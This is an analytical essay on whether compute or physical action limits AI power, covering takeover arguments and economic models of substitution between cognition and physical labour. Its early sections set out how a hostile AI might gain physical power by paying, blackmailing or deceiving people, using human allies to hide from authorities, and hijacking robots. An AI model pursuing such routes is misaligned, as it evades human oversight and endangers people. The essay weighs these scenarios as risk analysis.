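# Is compute or physical action the binding constraint on AI power?

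## What the two sides claim

An artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on computers, and most of what it produces is information, such as text, plans, designs and instructions. Researchers who study the risks and economic effects of AI have long disagreed about how much this limits its power. Some hold that an AI able to think well enough, or in enough copies, could get whatever physical capability it lacked by hiring people, persuading them or designing machines. Others hold that moving matter, running experiments and manufacturing take time and equipment that no amount of thinking can replace, and that these requirements limit how fast AI can have physical effects. The answer matters for forecasts of economic growth, and even more for judging whether an AI hostile to people could harm them.

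Compute means computing hardware and its running time, which determine how many AI systems can run, how fast, and how capable they are. Cognition means thinking work, such as planning, design, persuasion or analysis, whether people or AI systems do it. Physical actuation means acting on matter through human hands, robots, machine tools, laboratories or factories. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for safe AI-driven robots, observe that digital AI acts on the physical world only through human hands, whereas an AI in a robot acts on it directly.

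A binding constraint is the input whose scarcity limits the result now, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose a kitchen has ten cooks and one oven, the oven bakes eight loaves an hour, and a single cook can shape eight loaves in that time. A second oven would double the output, but an eleventh cook would add nothing. Economists call such inputs complements, and *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* says that complements make for a hard bottleneck.

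But ten idle cooks may find a workaround. They could make flatbread on the stove, rent the pizzeria's oven after midnight, or build a brick oven in the yard. Most arguments about AI and the physical world concern how much such workarounds can achieve.

### Why thinking might be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). (A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every domain.) To support this claim, they must explain how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, which is the subject of the book's sixth chapter, according to its online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

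*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, argues that an AI with only an internet connection can still do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do. It can get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking, as crime bosses have done from prison cells. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that software holds back today's robots more than hardware does, so a capable enough AI could take over robot bodies by hacking or persuasion, if companies had not already handed them over. They suggest that it might not need robots, because a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. This assumes that an AI can get a molecular design right with little experimentation.

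They offer some early examples of AI influencing what people do. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, large numbers of users demanded it back. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. These examples are weak support for the larger claim, because waiting for a parade takes an evening and no skill, and nobody in that crowd was carrying out a plan. They do establish that text on a screen can get people to go somewhere, which is the first step in the argument.

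Yudkowsky and Soares accept that physical work takes time. In their online answer *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they say that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour of shopping would remain, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times faster. Even instantaneous travel would make it only three times faster. But they argue that the experimental work can also be shortened, because a better thinker learns more from each experiment and runs experiments that are faster, more informative and more parallel. The two sides therefore disagree about how much time physical work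 must take, and settling that would require looking at particular technologies.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He assumes an AI about as good as a person at anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and estimates how many copies of it could run at once. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it. Dividing the training compute by the compute one copy uses in a year gives the number of copies the developer could run for a year on the same hardware. With his figures, which assume that such a system arrives around 2036, the result is several hundred million copies, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age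 population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

Karnofsky then describes how such a population might acquire physical resources by recruiting human allies, through threats or honest offers. The allies rent servers and buy property, which officially belongs to them, so the authorities have little reason to look closely. With the allies as cover, the AIs make more money, operate robots remotely and eventually build factories. He compares the AIs to a large and fast-growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and argues that anyone who would worry about those humans should also worry about the AIs.

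The weakest step in the argument is the one from money to factories. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, challenged it in a discussion with his readers. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers trying to build an army. Lee argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The skilled workers will work out what they are building, and some will report it. Building on a remote island would also attract attention, because the site would need a port, an airport and deliveries. Scattered secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war. One reader answered that he could earn money in a remote job today and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit. Both points seem right to me, because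 the reader is describing errands and Lee is describing heavy industry.

Lee's objection also relies on the AI needing secrecy, but an AI that companies openly deploy would not need it. Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will spread AI systems through the economy, including robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. Lee accordingly proposes keeping people in charge of the physical world, which implies that the barrier depends partly on policy.

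### Why thinking might not be enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Making an AI more capable therefore does not in itself give it more power. The AI still has to acquire that power, and people can obstruct it.

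Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument while accepting that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. How well a new model does on tests is not evidence for or against their argument.

The history of tools can support either side, though, because every tool took both thinking and a great deal of trial and error, and we cannot work out the proportions from the distinction between intelligence and power. Many of the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind are also institutional, such as safety rules, the slow reorganisation of firms, and the slow spread of new technology, which took decades for electricity and computers. Such limits can hold AI back even where the physical work would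 be quick. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, disputes both the slow spread and the idea of strict speed limits on AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, an AI would struggle to talk a technician into something ruinous. But paid work is usually in the worker's interest, so an AI that offers wages for an innocent-looking job doesn't need to be unusually persuasive. The prediction matters only where people would refuse the job if they understood it.

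James Fodor argues more forcefully for the physical side. His series *Critique of Superintelligence* criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence premise by premise, and he has since criticized stories of AI takeover in a similar way. He doubts that a shortage of thinkers holds science back. He notes that the number of academic articles per year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. He also argues that a program can master the board game Go by playing against itself but cannot do science that way, because the answers have to be found in the world.

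Fodor also argues that new weapons need precision factories, particular raw materials, repeated testing, and know-how that people gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. He expects a novel nanofactory to take years as well, no matter who supervises the hired workers. Relying on hired workers is also risky because a government can freeze the money that pays them.

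The fighter and carrier examples give only totals. Fifteen years of F-35 development include design reviews, redesigns and budget disputes, as well as metal-cutting and flight tests. An AI might shorten some of these enormously and others not at all, and the total alone does not show which. Article counts have a similar problem, since a hundred times as many papers need not mean a hundred times as much good thinking. Fodor has shown that the optimistic stories leave out expensive steps, but not how long those steps would take with far better planning.

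A more recent argument holds that physical action also limits how capable an AI can become. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, contends that an AI confined to a data centre could not become good at most tasks, because it needs practice and the practice data do not exist yet. Programming is the exception because code is text and the internet holds a great deal of it. The record for closing a funding round, or for judging which drone design would help an army most, is largely commentary. Reed argues that simulation cannot supply the missing data, since an AI cannot simulate the preferences of customers who have not yet revealed them. He still expects superintelligence eventually, through slow and costly deployment. An AI that learned very quickly once deployed would weaken his case, but he answers that nobody could develop one without varied real problems to test it on. That answer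 is plausible, but he supports it with argument rather than measurements.

### Three different questions

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. One question is whether physical action limits a single actor with a specific aim, such as an AI that wants one laboratory procedure done. Money can often solve that problem, because the actor needs only two technicians and can hire them away from other work. The technicians' speed and skill still limit how fast and how well the procedure is done. *Contra EY* stresses that an AI would depend on imperfect human hands for real-world research until it could build its own machines.

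Physical action may still limit the growth of the whole economy, because an economy cannot fix a shortage of workers by hiring. When one firm outbids another for electricians, the second firm loses them. Even *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, which forecasts an "intelligence explosion" of rapidly improving AI, treats physical labour as a significant bottleneck on total economic growth. Better planning can make each worker more productive, and robots can add to the workforce, but building robots also takes physical labour.

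Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls an AI self-sufficient when it comes with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain and multiply itself with no human labour, mental or physical. An AI that relied on hired people would not meet this definition. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects AI to be able to survive alone almost as soon as it can match people generally, partly because such an AI would learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can. He is therefore not reassured by the familiar argument that an AI that wiped out humanity would be committing murder-suicide, since nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. He is assuming a kind of AI that he thinks nobody has yet invented.

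The answer can differ depending on whether the question is about a single actor, the whole economy or the AI's own upkeep. An AI might complete a dangerous task in one rented laboratory while the pace of construction still limited economic growth, and the same AI might lose power if the staff of its power station stopped coming to work. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of laboratory assistants concerns a single actor, while Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption will take decades concerns the economy. Karnofsky starts with an actor hiring a few allies and ends with something like a rival civilisation, which needs an industrial base. Evidence that hiring allies is easy does not show that building that base would be.

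### Compute is a manufactured good

Compute is also a physical product, so the two proposed constraints overlap. Chips come from fabrication plants that cost billions of dollars. Construction crews put up the buildings that house the chips, and other crews maintain the power stations that supply their electricity. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies can run only on hardware that somebody has already built, and when they spend their earnings on more, factories have to make it. Research can get more thinking out of the same chips, as he also expects, but it doesn't increase the number of chips.

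The answer depends largely on the time span. The stock of chips is roughly fixed over a month, so it caps how much AI cognition anyone can buy. Over a decade, people and machines can enlarge that stock through construction, so limits on construction also limit AI cognition.

General argument does not get much further than this. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, recommends picking a specific technology, defining it concretely, and stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical actuators they have. The same approach suits work that has already happened, where one can ask what the extra thinking achieved, what it left undone, and whether hired people could do the rest.

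## How far thinking can replace physical work: the elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another, such as extra cooks for a second oven. Economists infer it from how firms respond to prices, since firms use relatively more of an input when it gets cheaper compared with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machines. Firms will use about 5% more machinery per worker if σ is 0.5, and about 20% more if σ is 2.

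AI could make thinking much cheaper than physical work. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is high, firms would redesign their operations to use a lot of thinking and little physical work. If σ is low, they would soon have more thinking than they could use.

### The production function

The usual way to turn σ into a statement about output is the constant-elasticity production function:

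Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, C is the amount of cognition and P is the amount of physical work. Each is measured as a multiple of its starting level, so C = 1 and P = 1 give Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much cognition matters, and at the starting level it equals cognition's share of total cost. The exponent ρ (rho) is σ converted to a form that simplifies the algebra. For example, σ = 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, and σ = 2 to ρ = 0.5. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, but as ρ approaches zero, output approaches C^a × P^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

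Suppose the two inputs matter equally (a = 0.5), physical work stays at 1, and cognition rises from 1 to 100. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so raising a number to the power ρ gives its reciprocal. The bracket becomes 0.5/100 + 0.5/1 = 0.505, and output is the reciprocal of that, 1.98. With 100 times as much cognition, output has not quite doubled. Other values of σ give very different results.

| σ | Output at C = 10 | Output at C = 100 | Output with unlimited C |
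|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling when σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative. As C grows, C^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only (1 − a)P^ρ in the bracket. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives a maximum output of P × (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2P with equal weights and σ = 0.5. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so C^ρ and output both grow without limit as C grows. The Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) also has no ceiling, but output grows more slowly.

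When output is close to its ceiling, more thinking adds almost nothing to it, so physical work is the binding constraint in a strict sense. At σ = 0.5 and C = 100, another 1% of cognition raises output by about 0.01%, while another 1% of physical work raises it by about 0.99%.

At σ = 2, the formula gives an output of 25 from a hundred units of thinking and no physical work. Thinking alone cannot make bread, so a σ above 1 cannot hold all the way down to zero physical work, even if it describes ordinary proportions well. How far σ falls below 1 matters more in practice than whether it does. At σ = 0.9, output has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 512 times the starting output, and a hundredfold increase in thinking still produces three quarters of what it would at σ = 1.

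### Hiring more hands

In this formula, hiring a worker increases P. At σ = 0.5, doubling physical work raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 4, and with C at 100, output rises from 1.98 to 3.92. Better instructions for the same workers have the same effect if they let each worker get more done. Even if each worker got ten times as much done, output would still have a ceiling, though one ten times as high.

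So whether hiring closes the gap depends on how far the buyer can increase P, which differs greatly between a single buyer and a whole economy. An AI, or a company that uses one, with $10 billion a year to spend on workers who cost $50,000 each can hire 200,000 of them. The American labour force has about 165 million people, so the buyer needs roughly one worker in 800 and can hire most of them without driving up wages much. Doubling its payroll doubles P, and if it buys thinking in proportion, output doubles as well, whatever σ is. Its limits are its budget, its recruits' skills, and the hours or months that each job takes.

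An economy cannot do this. If everyone in America tries to double the amount of physical work at once, the country needs twice as many physical workers. It can draw in some retired people and immigrants, move office workers into physical jobs, and build machines, but all of these take time.

The two cases also affect each other through wages. Suppose the whole economy, not just our buyer, acquires a hundred times as much thinking, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. Each unit of physical work then adds nearly four times as much to output as before. In a competitive market, pay would rise by the same factor, so a worker who cost $50,000 would now cost about $196,000 in the same purchasing power, and $10 billion a year would hire about 51,000 people instead of 200,000. Hired labour is therefore cheapest for an AI that gets ahead of everyone else, which is the situation that people who worry about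 a hostile AI usually imagine.

Destruction takes even less labour. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Strengthening a chain requires work on every link, but breaking any one link is enough to break it. His examples are a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A low σ therefore makes rapid growth harder but does not protect against sabotage.

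### What economists have measured

Economists have spent half a century estimating σ, mostly for capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour, but the average published estimate is too high. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found a mean of 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the convenient Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. However, researchers are less likely to publish negative or statistically insignificant estimates. With noisy data, only a large estimate can reach significance, so the noisiest studies tend to report the largest elasticities. Correcting for this bias lowers the mean to 0.5.

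Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to what they consider best practice, which is to compare industries rather than countries and to use data on the return to capital as well as on wages. This lowers the figure to 0.3, with a 95% upper bound of 0.6. They admit that the choice of best practice is subjective, although these two preferences are enough to produce the result. An earlier review of American estimates by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Both reviews put σ below 1, but their estimates imply very different limits on output once thinking becomes abundant. With equal weights on thinking and physical work, the ceiling is about 1.35 times the starting output if σ is 0.3 and roughly a hundred times if σ is 0.87.

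Both reviews cover substitution between capital and labour, and each of those categories includes both thinking and physical work. Labour includes a surgeon's diagnoses and operations, and capital includes data centres and excavators. An AI that replaces accountants and a robot that replaces bricklayers both substitute capital for labour, but here the AI counts as thinking and the robot as physical work. Estimates for computing hardware and AI researchers concern a third pair of inputs. The capital-labour figures are evidence that an economy's large inputs tend to be complements, and they give a range of values to try, but they don't measure the elasticity between thinking and physical work.

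Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that these figures are, if anything, too high for questions about bottlenecks. In their model, production consists of many tasks. A good enough machine can completely replace a person at any one task, but the tasks cannot easily replace one another. For example, a combine harvester can fully replace men with scythes, but no amount of harvesting makes up for a field that nobody sowed. When wages rise, firms give more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the capital-labour elasticity is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, for which they use 0.3.

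They support this with the history of computing. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become extremely cheap. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have moved so much work onto it that its share of their costs would have grown. In American private business, the share of income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This evidence is more relevant to AI than the usual capital-labour estimates, because it measures computing itself. But it comes from computers that mostly ran programs people had written for particular purposes, and AI may take over tasks that those computers could not do at any price.

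For the same reason, σ tends to rise over longer periods. In one evening the cooks are limited to the oven, recipes and kitchen they started with. In a year they can change the menu, and in ten years they can design a different kind of bakery. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much such changes of method have mattered by estimating growth if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, while its existing machines kept improving at their historical rate. They find that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) would have disappeared. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks left to people soon limit output.

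That figure is uncertain because nobody keeps records of which tasks were automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their data set also takes the machines as given, although inventing them took a lot of thought. Over decades, thinking changes the methods and therefore how much physical work a given result requires. But somebody had to build the new machines for each new method, so the gain in σ also took physical work and time.

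### What follows for growth

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much unlimited thinking would raise output if everything else stayed the same. American workers receive about two thirds of national income, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely from a computer. AI then does this third of the economy with infinite productivity. Output rises by about 19% at an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.3 (they print 18%), rises by half at σ = 0.5, and more than triples at σ = 0.75. If AI did only software, about 2% of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by roughly 2% at σ = 0.5.

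The 19% gain from infinite thought seems very small, partly because the calculation leaves displaced office workers idle. If they all took physical jobs and did them as well as the existing workers, physical labour would double, assuming that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each start as a third of the economy. The same kind of formula then gives a gain of 48% at σ = 0.3 and 100% at σ = 0.5. Hired labour therefore helps a good deal even at the scale of a whole economy, but once all the displaced office workers have been hired, capital and the physical workforce set the limit again.

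Much of the apparent disagreement among economists on this question comes from whether they assume that people can move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, answer the bottleneck objection with a case in which AI does 90% of all tasks at almost no cost and cannot do the remaining 10%. At σ = 0.5, they find that output increases a hundredfold, while the formula that Jones and Tonetti use gives only a tenfold increase. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu let every freed input move to the remaining tasks, so ten times as many people and machines work on them. Their calculation assumes that nothing is lost when accountants work as electricians or office towers serve as machine shops.

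At σ = 0.3 the corresponding gains are about 27-fold if everything moves and 2.7-fold if nothing does. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30% a year. A hundredfold increase could sustain that rate for more than seventeen years, and a 2.7-fold increase for less than four.

Erdil and Besiroglu say that growth would be blocked only if σ were below about a third, which they think is probably outside the plausible range. They conclude this too quickly, because their range comes from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke and is for capital and labour. If Jones and Tonetti are right that such figures overstate the elasticity between tasks, 0.3 is an ordinary value. But it is also wrong to assume a fixed list of tasks for a change that would take decades, and here the optimists have a point. Erdil and Besiroglu note that when tasks are complements, the last ones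 to be automated are the most valuable, because each removes one of the final bottlenecks. Growth would therefore look disappointing for a long time and then accelerate sharply, provided that machines can eventually do everything.

They also acknowledge that infinite input on the automated tasks is a simplifying assumption. With only ten times today's input on every task, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time of writing could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also have no good way to estimate what fraction of tasks could not be automated. They accept that if it were 25% and σ were about a third, the bottleneck could well prevent explosive growth.

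Erdil and Besiroglu think natural resources leave a lot of room for growth. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres. The physical stock of factories and machines would have to grow by about 30% a year. They observe that China's economy has sustained growth of around 10% a year and has reached about 15% in a single year, so the required rate is only double one already seen. But growing at 15% for one year is much easier than growing at 30% for a decade. Whether industry can expand that fast depends on construction and machine-building, and knowing σ does little to settle it.

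In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates when automation spreads over time and also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If all machines start improving as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite in the model before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If people must keep even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth figures for the next 75 years would be too similar to tell these futures apart.

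*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Timing also divides them. Replying to a different version of Jones's paper, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because the blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Someone can accept that the last tasks to be automated hold back growth and still think that machines will be able to do them in ten years.

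Forecasts of scientific progress also depend on σ, though less visibly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Their basic model counts only cognitive effort. To account for laboratories and experiments, they combine cognitive and physical inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes σ at 1. They give cognition a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. Extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so making technology advance ten times as fast would require about 21.5 times the cognitive effort even without physical limits. With physical inputs fixed, this rises by a factor of 3.73, to about 80 times. The physical limits hardly matter in this model, because AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade even in their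 conservative scenario.

This conclusion depends heavily on σ being 1. With σ at 0.5 and their other numbers unchanged, unlimited thinking with fixed laboratories makes technology advance only about 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration would then need at least 6.5 times as much physical research capacity. Without any increase in that capacity, it becomes possible only when σ exceeds about 0.72, which is within the range of Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke but above the upper bound in Gechert and colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic case, in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. The ten-million-fold increase in effort then gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, above the 15% that would count as a tenfold acceleration. That figure does not allow for ideas becoming harder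 to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

Another of their replies is that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made no progress. But if people need both mathematics and medicines, a century of mathematics does not make up for missing medicines, which is the weak-links problem again. A better reply is that abundant thinking would make each experiment far more informative, and that society would move people into laboratory work, perhaps under AI management, until robots took over. Only about ten million people in the world do research, so increasing the number of laboratory workers several times over would take tens of millions of recruits from a population of eight billion. In that respect, science resembles the single buyer more than the whole economy. Training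 and equipping the recruits would take longer than finding the money for their wages, and some experiments, such as drug trials, would take just as long with more staff.

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 growth model goes further and assumes that AI can do any human task, including physical ones, given enough computation. All the work that holds back growth is eventually automated, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, changes one assumption. It makes physical tasks far more expensive to automate than cognitive ones, and allows some to be impossible. This follows Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for computers, while logic and arithmetic are the reverse. If an essential physical task cannot be automated, people go on doing it, and labour keeps a positive share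 of income however much computing power there is.

The size of that share follows from the Cobb-Douglas function that Bara uses, which holds each input's share of income constant. The function also puts no ceiling on output. If thinking and physical work have equal weights and computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by 10% a year indefinitely with the same number of workers. People remain necessary, but growth is still very fast, which would be impossible in the long run if σ were 0.5. If the physical tasks can be automated, but only with a very large amount of computation, there will eventually be enough computation to automate them.

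Bara's model also understates how hard physical work is to automate. The amount of any task that gets done is L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computation needed to match one unit of human work. If α is finite, computing power alone can lay bricks in the model. A real bricklaying robot also needs motors, steel and a factory to build it, which the equation leaves out.

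## AI research: when computing hardware is the scarce physical input

AI research needs less physical work than almost any other kind of research. Researchers write their ideas as code and test them on a computer, without laboratory animals, test flights or machine shops. The only physical input they can't do without is computing hardware. If better thinking can make up for limited physical resources in any field, it should do so in this one, and some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that it will. In these forecasts, AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

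### What the chips do

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute goes into the long final run that produces a new model. Researchers use experimental compute to test a new design or a new mix of data, usually on a smaller model. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the developer's own research.

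Final training runs use a small part of AI developers' research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final runs also took a minority of the compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending while preparing to go public.

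AI researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for chips. Suppose a developer's chips can run 100 experiments a week, and its staff think of 100 worth running. A million AI researchers might add ten million ideas within a day, but the chips would then run fewer than 100 experiments a week, because some of them would be running the AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

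More thinking could still help the AI researchers pick the best 100 of those ten million ideas, stop failing experiments early, or work out from a small model what a large one would do. They may be getting better at picking. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The comparison did not measure how many experiments a better decision saves.

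### Two opposite answers from one data set

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers. They inferred it from how developers responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and the price of compute from cloud rental rates. Pay data came from company accounts or, where there were none, from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

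They then ran the analysis in two ways. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute were strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

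An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a developer responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The quantity has changed by the square of the change in price, so σ is 2. Suppose also that the developer's largest model has grown 1,000-fold. A full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to pay, because the model grew faster than the price of compute fell, and the developer can run only a tenth as many per researcher. A hundredfold rise in the price of experiments has cut their number only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

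Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

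The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. I would not go that far, because with different compute prices the first method also implies that researchers and compute are complements, although the estimate of 0.89 is within the margin of error of 1.

Research compute is the weakest number in the data. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every developer in every year. The number of full-size experiments a developer can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so this number is constant in their data and all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from hiring. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development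 compute implies a ratio of about nine to one, rather than one to three. A different ratio would not be a problem if it had stayed constant, but there is little public evidence on whether it did.

Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but adjusting for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

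### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a fixed stock of chips supports many experiments, and better thinking can get more out of those chips. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from small models but assume that researchers do not get better at it, although AI researchers might.

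The evidence so far is somewhat discouraging. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that training algorithms have become about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest. Someone who tested only small models would have missed much of that progress. But researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they kept getting larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different improvements.

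The answer matters because of how research feeds on itself. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with this equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it rises. F is research effort, which combines research compute K and thinking L through the constant-elasticity production function. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, φ determines whether good algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and θ is a constant. With K fixed and σ below 1, F has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion. With σ above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, and earlier research has not settled whether it does.

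Forethought, a research organisation, replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If doubling A doubles both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, F doubles too, and φ + λ > 1 is enough whatever the value of σ. This argument holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they need to test ideas on models as good as the latest ones. A developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can train a more capable model on the same chips, and a full-size experiment then uses as many chips as before.

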